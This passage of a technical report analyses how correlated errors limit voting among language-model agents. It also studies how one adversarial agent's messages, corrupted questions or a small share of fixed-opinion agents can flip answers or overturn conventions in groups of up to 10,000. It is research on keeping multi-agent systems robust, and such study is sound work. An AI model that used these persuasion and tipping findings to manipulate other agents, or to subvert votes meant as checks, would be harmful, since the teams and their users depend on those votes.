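γ is 0 for independent agents, because q = p̄², and 1 for agents that are always right or wrong together. When copies answer separately, q is the average of p² over the questions, so γ is the variance of p divided by p̄(1 − p̄).

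The formula comes from the variance of the vote share, the fraction of the team that is right. For independent agents this variance is p̄(1 − p̄)/n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)γ, because each agent's vote also varies with the votes of the n − 1 others.

At γ = 0.1, three agents are equivalent to 2.5 independent votes, nine to 5, 21 to 7 and 101 to 9.2 (own calculation). By this measure, a team of any size is equivalent to at most 1/γ independent votes, which is ten here.

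γ measures how much the vote share varies, but it is a weak guide to whether the majority is right. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions and both have γ = 0.1. The first has p = 0.93 on half the questions and p = 0.67 on the other half, so a very large team of its copies gets every question right. The second has p = 0.84 on 10 of every 11 questions and p = 0.4 on the other one, so a very large team of its copies gets only about 91% right. Ten independent voters with the same 80% accuracy would be right 98% of the time, which differs from both results (own calculation).

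Real data show the same gap between the effective number of votes and the accuracy gained by voting. Bay and Yearick estimated a correlation of 0.41 from 10,000 answers per problem by Llama 3 70B on grade-school mathematics. That correlation limits any number of copies to 2.4 effective votes, yet voting raised accuracy from 93% to 97%. They therefore use the effective number to estimate a model's average score on a test, and treat choosing an answer as a separate problem with its own limit.

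The formula also assumes that γ stays constant as the team grows. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), the agents' written reasoning became more alike as their number increased. Similar wording is only a rough guide to similar errors, but if γ also rises with n, the formula overstates what the extra agents add. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a small pilot experiment to estimate whether a given kind of team has a hard ceiling or keeps gaining independent evidence as it grows.

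### Measured correlations

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured γ for a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors, γ, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more such models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

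The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and together they scored about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from the simulation. On 29 of those 51, all nine chose the same wrong label (own calculation). Methods that gave more weight to better judges recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across four sets of questions.

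Some of this correlation may come from items that are hard or have no clear answer. To allow for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. The shuffled errors had a correlation of only 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of the 0.391. But an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model, and this method would count errors on it as shared mistakes instead of shared difficulty. Even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

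Copies of one model share even more errors than these nine different models did. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code and spotting misconceptions. Each model voted to approve or reject every item four times, three of them with some randomness switched on.

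Li and Hai assume that an agent approves when a hidden score falls on one side of a cut-off, and they estimate the "latent" correlation between two votes' hidden scores. For repeated votes by the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. For pairs of open models from different families, the average was about 0.6. Taking the majority of three votes by one model reduced the loss, which combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by only 0.001.

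A latent correlation is a different quantity from the γ in the effective-votes formula and is usually larger. For agents that are right half the time, a latent correlation of 0.84 corresponds to a γ of about 0.63, and 0.6 to about 0.41, which is close to Kohli's figure (own calculation). Putting 0.84 into Li and Hai's formula for a majority vote of unlimited size gives an error rate of 17.9% when each agent errs 20% of the time (own calculation). By that estimate, a team of any size made up of such copies would be only slightly more accurate than a single copy.

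Debating agents probably vary more than this. Li and Hai's models mostly had to answer with a single word, which left little room for random variation. When five of the models reasoned step by step before checking claims, the correlation between repeated votes fell from 1.00 to 0.80, with a wide margin of error. In Amayuelas and colleagues' debates on popular misconceptions, the first answers of the two honest copies of Llama 3 8B overlapped enough to imply a γ of at least about 0.18 (own calculation).

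The figures of Li and Hai also mix shared difficulty with shared mistakes. They calculated the correlation separately for items that did and did not deserve approval, but each group still contains easy and hard items, and agents that all find the same items hard will have correlated errors. This is also why one model's answers can have a correlation near 0.4 across a whole test, where p varies from question to question, but almost none within a single problem. The variation does lasting damage to a vote only where it takes p below one half or, with several options, where it makes a wrong answer the most common one. A correlation coefficient alone doesn't show how often that happens.

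### One wrong vote among copies

Even if nine agents are worth only two independent votes, a lone adversary among them still has one of the nine votes the script counts. Its power does not rise to something like a third. Correlation makes the honest copies agree more often, and when they agree on the right answer, they outvote the adversary. If the copies always give the same answer, an adversary that only votes does no harm in a team of three or more, although the team is then no more accurate than a single copy.

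For less extreme cases, the penalty is the average of the formula for independent voters over all questions. Let f be the density of p, which describes how common questions of each difficulty are. With n = 2m + 1 agents and two answer options,

P(n) = C(2m, m) ∫ p · p^m · (1 − p)^m · f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then f(p) = 1 and the integral equals (m + 1)! m!/(2m + 2)!. Multiplying by C(2m, m) gives 1/(2(2m + 1)), so the penalty is 1/(2n) (own calculation). Dilution is therefore exactly proportional, with the penalty falling from 16.7 points with three agents to 5.6 with nine.

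A similar result holds for other spreads of difficulty. The adversary's vote matters only if the 2m honest copies split evenly, which has probability C(2m, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^m. This probability integrates to exactly 1/n over p from 0 to 1. As the team grows, it becomes increasingly concentrated around p = ½, since a large group rarely splits evenly on a question that most copies get right or most get wrong. Near p = ½, the honest agent that the adversary replaced would have been right about half the time. For large teams, the penalty is therefore approximately f(½)/(2n), provided that f is continuous and above zero at ½ (own calculation).

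In a large team, only questions on which the model is almost evenly divided contribute to the penalty. The range of such questions narrows as 1/√n, and the chance that one vote decides a question within that range also falls as 1/√n, so the penalty falls as 1/n. The elections that Gelman, Katz and Bafumi studied showed roughly the same pattern, probably for the same reason.

The table uses f(p) = 2p, which makes high values of p more common than low ones, so a single copy is right on two thirds of the questions. The last column shows the penalty for independent voters who are right two thirds of the time on every question (own calculation).

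| Team size | All honest copies | One adversary | Penalty | Penalty with independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 points | 29.6 points |
| 9 | 72.7% | 66.7% | 6.1 points | 11.4 points |
| 21 | 73.9% | 71.4% | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 51 | 74.5% | 73.5% | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 101 | 74.8% | 74.3% | 0.5 points | under 0.1 points |

In small teams, the adversary's vote does less harm among copies than among independent voters, because the copies are nearly unanimous on many questions. At 31 agents, it starts to do more harm among copies. From that size on, the harm shrinks much faster among independent voters, while among copies it continues to fall roughly as 1/n.

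The copies in this example have a γ of 0.25, so even 101 of them are equivalent to fewer than four independent votes. Adding copies still dilutes the adversary's vote, which lowers the team's accuracy by only half a point, but it doesn't correct the errors the copies share. Those errors mostly affect the all-honest column, where accuracy can't exceed 75% because p is below one half on a quarter of the questions.

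The penalty is even smaller if the model wavers (p near ½) on very few questions. A test with many such questions would give the adversary's vote more influence, so the same team may show different penalties on two tests with the same average score.

### When one message persuades every copy

Adding copies works less well against the adversary's messages, because an argument that exploits a gap in one copy's knowledge exploits the same gap in the others. Susceptibility may therefore be close to zero on most questions and high on a few, which an average over all questions would not show.

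Suppose a test has 100 questions of three kinds (own calculation). On 60 of them, each copy is right 95% of the time, whether or not it has read the adversary's message. On another 20, reading the message lowers its accuracy from 80% to 30%. On the remaining 20, it is right 20% of the time either way.

Reading the adversary's message lowers the average copy's accuracy from 77% to 67%. A very large team gets 80% right without the adversary, because p is above one half on the first two kinds of question. With the adversary, p stays above one half only on the first kind, and the team gets 60% right. The team's loss of 20 points is twice the average copy's loss.

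The table shows the results for several team sizes, assuming two answer options and copies that react to the message independently of each other for a given question (own calculation).

| Team size | All honest | One adversary | Penalty | Penalty under proportional dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.6% | 56.8% | 22.8 points | 22.8 points |
| 7 | 80.0% | 61.6% | 18.4 points | 9.8 points |
| 21 | 80.0% | 60.4% | 19.6 points | 3.3 points |
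| Very large | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points | 0 points |

Adding honest copies reduces the penalty slightly at first, because the adversary's own vote loses weight. After seven agents the penalty rises again, because a larger team is more likely to get the 20 vulnerable questions wrong.

If the same average loss were spread evenly, the result would be the opposite. Every copy would go from 77% to 67% on every question, so p would stay above one half and a very large team would get everything right with or without the adversary. The adversary lowers a very large team's accuracy by the share of questions on which its message moves p from above one half to below it, minus the share on which it moves p the other way. Accuracy doesn't change when the message persuades copies on questions the team would have got wrong anyway, or persuades too few to overturn a correct majority.

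When a question has more answer options, the right answer can win by a narrow lead that is easy to overturn. Suppose that 30% of copies choose the right answer, 20% choose the most popular wrong one and the rest are spread across the other options. An adversary arguing for that wrong answer needs to convert about 17% of the copies that were right (own calculation), compared with 37.5% on a two-option question with p = 0.8.

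The example keeps susceptibility fixed as the team grows, which is probably too pessimistic for some teams. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, honest agents became harder to persuade when they had more honest team-mates. On the 20 vulnerable questions, most of a copy's team-mates would start with the right answer, and reading eight or ten of them might keep p above one half, which would shrink the penalty again.

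There is little data on how often one message persuades most copies on the same question, but *Who Convinced Whom?* offers some hints by comparing debate with reflection. Among three copies of one model, debate raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Over twelve rounds, the copies' combined votes came close to being worth only one independent vote.

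The same experimenters interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. Of the agents that went on to change their answers, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer when interrupted, before writing any reasoning of their own. The figure was 13% to 35% for agents that changed their answers during reflection. If reading a message is often enough to change an answer, copies with the same weights that read the same message seem likely to react alike. This is an inference, however, because the debates had no adversary and each copy also saw its own earlier answer.

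A direct test would take little compute. An experimenter could show the adversary's message to 50 copies separately, one question at a time, and count the questions on which most copies were right before reading it and wrong afterwards. On two-option questions, that count would give the penalty that remains in a very large team, at least when the agents read nothing else.

### Corrupted questions that reach every copy

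Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, studied a different kind of attack that also reaches every agent. They corrupted mathematics questions with stray punctuation or spelling mistakes and gave every copy the same corrupted text. The copies answered without communicating, and a script took the most common answer. The experiment covered six open models, four sets of problems and teams of up to 25 copies.

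Spelling mistakes taken from Wikipedia's edit history did the most damage. The table shows the average accuracy over all models and problem sets.

| Copies | Clean questions | Misspelled questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 60.6% | 8.2 points |
| 5 | 76.0% | 67.4% | 8.6 points |
| 10 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 8.7 points |

Larger teams did better on both versions, but the gap between the versions did not close. Across five models, it was 7.3 points with one copy and 7.9 with 20 (own calculation). This excludes a sixth model, Gemma 3 4B, because some of its published figures for 20 copies appear to belong to other models.

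In Alavi and colleagues' averages, the gap with the heaviest stray punctuation was 3.6 points for one copy and 4.2 for ten. These figures don't support their claim that five to ten copies largely neutralise the punctuation.

Alavi and colleagues suggest that corrupted text makes a model repeat the same mistakes, so its copies agree on a wrong answer instead of correcting each other. In one of their examples, a question about a woman who uses four eggs a day for baking had "with four" misspelled as "Width four". The model took the four to be a number of muffins, called it irrelevant and gave the wrong total. If most copies misread the sentence in the same way, a vote among them will produce the wrong answer. Alavi and colleagues acknowledge, though, that they did not separate the effect of correlated errors from the benefit of voting.

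This is indirect evidence about a lone adversary, because none of the agents was adversarial. It is consistent with the idea that voting among copies of a model can't remove an influence that reaches all of them. But when the question itself is corrupted, no agent has the original text, whereas honest agents in a debate can still compare the adversary's message with the intact question and their team-mates' answers.

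## Whether mixing different models restores the protection

An honest agent that runs on a different model may protect a team better than another copy of the model the team already uses. If the adversary's argument exploits a gap in the copies' knowledge that the different model doesn't share, the agent running on that model may notice the error and point it out to the rest. This works less well the more often models make the same mistakes, and different models do so surprisingly often.

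### Replacing one copy with a different model

Nilayam and colleagues tested this with teams of three that debated for five rounds, counting the first answers as a round. The questions were 262 hard mathematics problems and 682 science problems from a test called SciBench, and each team answered every question three times. They compared three teams:

- three honest copies of one model
- two honest copies and an adversary on the same model
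- one honest copy, the same adversary, and an honest agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI

The table shows the flip rate, the share of questions on which at least one honest agent ended up wrong after all of them had started out right.

| Copies and test | Three honest copies | One copy is the adversary | Adversary, one copy and gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
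| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In all three settings, the attacked team had a lower flip rate with gpt-oss-120b than with a second honest copy. On mathematics, the flip rate with gpt-oss-120b was even lower than with three honest copies.

In the teams of Llama copies, just under 90% of answer changes ended in a wrong answer, with or without the adversary. But after reading the first messages, the honest agents changed 38.5% of their answers when the team included an adversary, compared with 21.8% when it didn't. Changes to a wrong answer therefore rose from about 19% of all answers to 34%. With gpt-oss-120b in the team, this share fell to 13% (own calculation).

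Part of the drop in the flip rate comes from how it is counted. A question counts if at least one agent gives up a correct answer. The attacked team of copies had two Llama agents that could do so, while the mixed team had one Llama agent and gpt-oss-120b, which may be hard to persuade. At least one of the two Llama agents flipped on 30.8% of questions, so on average each flipped on at least 15.4%. If gpt-oss-120b never flipped but did nothing to help its team-mate, the mixed team's flip rate would also be at least 15.4%. The measured rate was 6.1%, so the remaining Llama agent probably became harder to persuade.

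The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 4.6% for GPT-4.1 on mathematics, and the measured rate was 5.4%, so the different model may not have protected its GPT-4.1 team-mate there at all. On SciBench the minimum is about 3.7%, and the margin of error on the measured 2.6% extends roughly to that minimum (own calculation, assuming the questions counted for each team were about equally easy to lose).

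### A different model or a stronger one

The Llama agents may have benefited because gpt-oss-120b was better at mathematics, rather than because it was a different model. In debates without an adversary, two Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b team-mate went from 43.8% correct before the discussion to 71.1% after it. With a third Llama agent instead, accuracy fell from 44.3% to 41.8%. A stronger Llama model might have helped just as much. An experiment could separate the two explanations by replacing a Llama agent with a different model that is no more accurate.

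SciBench comes closest to such a test. Replacing a GPT-4.1 copy with gpt-oss-120b in the attacked team raised the honest agents' accuracy after the first exchange only from 69.1% to 70.2%, so gpt-oss-120b probably had little advantage on this benchmark. The flip rate still fell by almost two thirds. This is some evidence that using different models in itself helps, although the way the flip rate is counted could explain much of the fall.

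The adversary's mathematical errors were also easy for a model to check, as Nilayam and colleagues point out. They varied the adversary's message from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, testing each version on 100 mathematics problems with teams of GPT-4.1. The flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 10.0% and did not rise steadily as the arguments became more elaborate. This result may not apply to more deceptive attacks, and a different honest model might give less protection against an insider trained to persuade, such as the one Ju and colleagues built.

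The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a team adds honest agents of either kind, because every team had three members. It does show that one honest agent can protect a team more than another.

### When the different model is the adversary

An outside model added to a team may itself be the adversary. Nilayam and colleagues tested this too, filling the third place in a team with a copy, an honest outsider or an adversarial outsider. The table shows the honest copies' accuracy at the end of the debate. The outsider was gpt-oss-120b for the two larger models and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which was tested on grade-school mathematics.

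| Honest copies | With another copy | With an honest outsider | With an adversarial outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The adversary seems to have done more damage when it ran on a different model from the other agents. After one exchange, Llama 3.1 70B agents were right 34.2% of the time with a gpt-oss-120b adversary and 40.6% of the time with a Llama 3.1 70B adversary.

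Whether an outsider is worth including depends on the probability q that it is an adversary. If an honest outsider improves the result by B, and an adversarial one worsens it by D, including it pays off on average when (1 − q)B is larger than qD. The break-even probability is therefore

q* = B / (B + D)

Nilayam and colleagues report values of 98.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 76.5% for the small Llama. Taken literally, the first figure means a developer should include an outsider even if it is almost certainly malicious. The figure is so high because they calculate B and D from the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, that share had little room to rise, so D was only 0.9 points.

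The final accuracies in the table instead give break-even probabilities of 59% for Llama 3.1 70B, 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for the small Llama (own calculation). The GPT-4.1 figure is unreliable because it depends on a loss of only 0.3 points. All three figures assume that losing a correct answer matters as much as gaining one. Nilayam and colleagues note that the break-even probability is lower for anyone who minds losing a correct answer more than missing a correction.

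### How often different models make the same mistake

Two models that are both wrong reinforce each other only if they choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs agreed on average 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

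More accurate models agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and, where they had the data, for similar size and architecture. On the four-option questions, pairs from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. When one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the pair agreed about 5 points more often. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

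Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Agreement was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explained little of the trend.

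Both studies used models that are now old, but the pattern also appears among newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known answer. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, the average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models.

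The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so a small open model would add more independence to a team than another leading model would, but small open models are also less accurate. The three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, and a panel of six leading and five open models was equivalent to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the panel of eleven. On 300 safety questions, where the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the open ones, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Both differences in accuracy amount to ten questions or fewer.

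Different models' errors are even more similar in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, since an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

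### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Shared mistakes weakened a vote among different models in a recent test of legal knowledge. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models from 12 developers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some of that agreement is automatic if the average includes questions that only one model missed. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

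In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the average model was right 74.6% of the time, and the majority vote scored almost 10 points higher, beating 11 of the 15 models (own calculation). The vote fell short of the best model partly because ten of the others scored below 80% and could outvote it. A team that doesn't know in advance which member is best would still benefit from the vote, so the paper's conclusion that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together is too strong.

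The researchers also found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, regardless of developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But this comparison counts correct answers as well as mistakes, so accurate models would look similar even if their errors had nothing in common. Kim and colleagues' method avoids this problem, so their results are better evidence that models make more similar mistakes as they improve.

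Some of the shared failures came from the questions themselves. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received or to a very recent court ruling, and one contained contradictory figures. No honest model could reliably correct its teammates on questions like these.

The 87% figure is still a concern for a mixed team with an adversary, because honest agents from several developers may already favour the wrong answer the adversary argues for.

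Multiple-choice tests can also make mixed teams look safer than they are. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 79 graduate-level science questions to a range of models, first with answer options and then without. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, but without them, all the models failed on the same 10. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no vote among them could have been right on those.

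### Mixing models compared with adding copies

Different models fail together less often than copies of the same model do. Chen estimated that the correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for six different models with similar accuracy. A vote among three answers from different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best model. On mathematics problems, the advantage was 2.0 points, which is too small to rule out chance.

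That comparison used models of similar quality. Chen formed every possible team of three from 15 models of unequal quality. On average, the majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the team's best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. Even without an adversary, weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* more directly compares mixing models with adding agents, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a vote, 16 copies of one model scored 65.3%, four agents on different models scored 67.3%, and two agents with both different models and different role instructions scored 67.7%. Four agents on different models also outscored 16 copies in debates. However, the score for copies is an average over three single-model teams, so a mixed team could beat it and still do worse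 than 16 copies of the best model.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared mixed teams with the best single-model team and found that the mixed teams mostly did worse. Each mixed team had ten agents, five on each of two small models, and debated for three rounds. On hard arithmetic, a team of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B agents was right 33.7% of the time, less than either ten Qwen agents (58.8%) or ten Llama agents (39.3%). A team of Llama and Ministral 3 8B agents scored 62.0% on the same test, well above ten Llama agents (39.3%) or ten Ministral agents (20.7%). On difficult exam questions, both mixed teams scored below the better of their two models.

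By the last round, 65% to 85% of the agents in these mixed teams gave the answer most common among their peers, about the same share as in most teams of copies. This share includes agents that agreed because they were right, and each mixed team answered only 100 questions per test, in a single run. Still, the result suggests that agents on different models can follow one another as readily as copies do.

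None of these comparisons between mixing models and adding agents included an adversary, but the earlier example of an argument that persuades every copy shows how mixing might change an adversary's effect. In that example, the adversary's message lowered each copy's accuracy from 80% to 30% on 20 of 100 two-option questions, which lowered a very large team's score by 20 points. Suppose some of the honest agents run on a second model that is equally accurate but stays at 80% on those 20 questions after reading the message. Once the second model makes up more than 40% of the honest agents, the team gets those questions right and the loss disappears. If the message also works on the second model for half of the 20 questions, a loss of at least 10 points remains whatever the mix (own calculation).

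A single agent on the second model would help a large team little through its vote alone. Among 20 honest agents, it would raise the average accuracy on the vulnerable questions from 30% to 32.5%, so most votes would still be wrong. In a team of three with one adversary, both honest agents have to be right, and it would raise the chance of a correct vote on such a question from 9% to 24% (own calculation). To do more for a large team, it would have to change its team-mates' answers, as gpt-oss-120b seems to have done with the Llama agent. That is probably harder with 19 team-mates who have all accepted the adversary's argument than with one. A team that grows by adding copies of the first model may therefore lose some of the protection the second model gave it, unless it also adds more agents on the second model.

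## Groups of dozens to thousands

In a group of fifty or a thousand agents, one adversary's effect depends on whether its power comes from its share of the group or from the number of agents its message reaches. Suppose a group adopts the adversary's choice only when a fixed critical share c of its agents hold that choice and never change it. One adversary is 1/n of a group of n, so it can turn the group alone only if n is at most 1/c. With a critical share of 10%, it can turn a group of ten but not a group of eleven (own calculation), so dilution would be abrupt instead of gradual. But if every agent reads the adversary's message and a quarter of the honest agents are persuaded by it, that fraction stays the same however large the group is.

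### Overturning a convention

Most evidence on critical shares comes from the naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a short list, and both gain 100 points if the names match or lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its own last few meetings and does not know it belongs to a larger group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that groups of up to 200 language-model agents settle on a single name this way.

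They then tested how many agents it takes to overturn such a convention. Single agents had little or no preference between the two names, the letters Q and M, but groups that started without a history settled on M more often than on Q. The researchers filled every agent's memory with one name and added agents that always gave the other. The table shows how many of these added agents it took to switch the group to their name (the shares were calculated for this report).

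| Model | Group size | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |

The critical share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which name the group was using. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the name Q without any adversary, so their critical share of zero does not measure the effect of an attack.

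The 2% is one agent in a group of 48. Groups of Llama 3 70B kept using Q when left alone, so a single agent did overturn the convention, although the result comes from only three runs. If the critical share were 2% at every size, one agent would be enough in groups of up to 50 (own calculation). The limit could be higher, because one agent is the smallest share that can be tested in a group of 48, and a smaller share might be enough in a larger group.

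A lone adversary is much weaker in the other results. If the critical share is 12.5%, one agent would be enough to turn only groups of up to eight, and at 21% only groups of up to four (own calculation). Ashery and colleagues also put a single agent that always said Q into groups of 24 that had settled on M. The memories of some Llama 3 70B agents briefly contained only successful uses of Q, so a lone adversary can temporarily convert some agents even when it is too weak to turn the group.

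### Populations of up to 10,000

These groups were small enough for chance to affect the results. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, simulated much larger groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. To reduce the computation needed, they listed all 85 memories an agent could have in a two-name game with a memory of three meetings. For each memory, they recorded each model's probability of choosing each name, and the simulated agents drew their choices from those probabilities.

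As the population grew, the critical share sometimes rose and sometimes fell before settling at a stable value. Takeovers also became more predictable, because chance matters less in a large population. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had reported a similar pattern in this kind of game, with simulations matching deterministic predictions above a critical population size.

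Once the critical share is stable, the number of adversaries needed grows in proportion to the population. At a share of 3%, it takes 30 adversaries in a population of 1,000 and 300 in one of 10,000 (own calculation). A single agent can therefore no longer overturn an established convention. But the stable value can't be used to predict what happens in a team of ten, because the share may be quite different in small groups.

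The stable value also depends on which convention the adversaries attack. In one experiment that used words for emotions as the names, 3% of agents in populations running on a DeepSeek model could replace "sadness" with "joy", but replacing "joy" with "sadness" took more than 63%.

Adversaries can sometimes succeed with a smaller share of the population by switching what they promote partway through. In a population running on a Qwen model, they needed to be 17% of the population to replace "sadness" with "fear" directly, but only 14% if they promoted "surprise" first. Such opportunities were uncommon, and the number of adversaries needed was still a share of the population rather than a fixed number.

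### Well-connected agents and visible opinions

An agent's share of the conversation can be larger than its share of the group. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median critical share was 2.6% when the adversaries had the best-connected positions, 16.0% when they were placed at random and 34.9% when they had the worst-connected positions.

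That network had an average of 8.64 links per agent and a maximum of 100. An adversary with 100 links takes part in about 12 times as many meetings as the average agent, so by this measure it counts as about 12 agents in 10,000 (own calculation). That share is still far below most of the critical shares that Passaro and colleagues measured.

Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 adversaries out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention the model favoured less. These counts are rough because the search for the critical share was precise only to about 100 agents. The same model abandoned two other conventions with no adversaries, so the six were probably already fragile. A single agent may be able to change a very large group's choice if that choice is close to collapse.

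The 2026 experiments by De Marzo and colleagues are closer to an open discussion, because each agent saw the current opinions of all the others. The researchers added agents with fixed opinions to groups of 50 ordinary agents. In some cases, fewer than one fixed-opinion agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to change the group's opinion, and the group kept its new opinion after the fixed-opinion agents left.

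Their theory extends the majority-following rule to these groups. Let z be the number of never-changing agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let s be 1 or −1 depending on which side they support. The group's average opinion m then settles where

m = tanh[β(m + h)] + z(s − m)

The group tips when z is so large that no solution remains on the group's original side. With a majority force β of 2 and no leaning (h = 0), tipping takes 19 never-changing agents for every 100 ordinary ones. It takes 40 if the model leans toward the group's original opinion by 0.2, and 4 if it leans toward the adversaries' opinion by the same amount (own calculation).

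De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, which may not reflect the group's actual make-up. If five agents that never change their opinion would tip a group of 50, one adversary posting under five names could do the same. Adding honest agents protects a group only if each member can post under just one name.

### Conventions and true answers

Agents in the naming game earn points only for matching, so it makes sense for them to adopt a name that others have started to use. Neither that name nor their previous one is correct, and the agents don't give reasons. However, an honest agent debating a question with a right answer has grounds for keeping its own answer.

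This could make a known answer much harder to overturn than a convention. Models' resistance to seven unanimous peers was used earlier to estimate that honest agents lean toward their own answer by 1.5. With that lean and β = 2, the formula has no tipping point, and at least 88% of honest agents would keep the right answer no matter how many agents with fixed answers opposed them (own calculation). The figure applies to questions the model can answer and to adversaries that state a choice without arguing for it.

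Debate also gives the adversary advantages that it lacks in the naming game, where it can't argue for its choice and meets one partner at a time. With one adversary in a group of 24, the chance that an agent's last five meetings include the adversary is 20%. In a group of 1,000, it is 0.5% (own calculation). This drop in contact helps explain why one agent has so little influence in large naming games. It doesn't happen in a debate where every agent reads every message.

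The two settings also define success differently. In the naming game, agents that never change their choice succeed only when nearly the whole group adopts it. In a debate that ends in a vote, an adversary can cause a wrong answer by persuading far fewer agents, especially if the honest ones already disagree. Adversaries could therefore reduce a group's accuracy even when they are well below the critical share for a complete takeover.

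### The one-third limit

In distributed computing, the study of how separate computers coordinate, a classical result guarantees that a group can agree if fewer than a third of its members are adversaries. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states this as f < n/3, where f is the number of faulty members in a group of n. A group with one adversary therefore needs at least four members.

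Three members are too few because the faulty one can tell each of the others something different. When the two honest members compare what they heard, neither knows whether the original message or the other's report of it was false. A fourth member provides another report, which resolves the uncertainty. The limit applies when members cannot prove what someone else told them.

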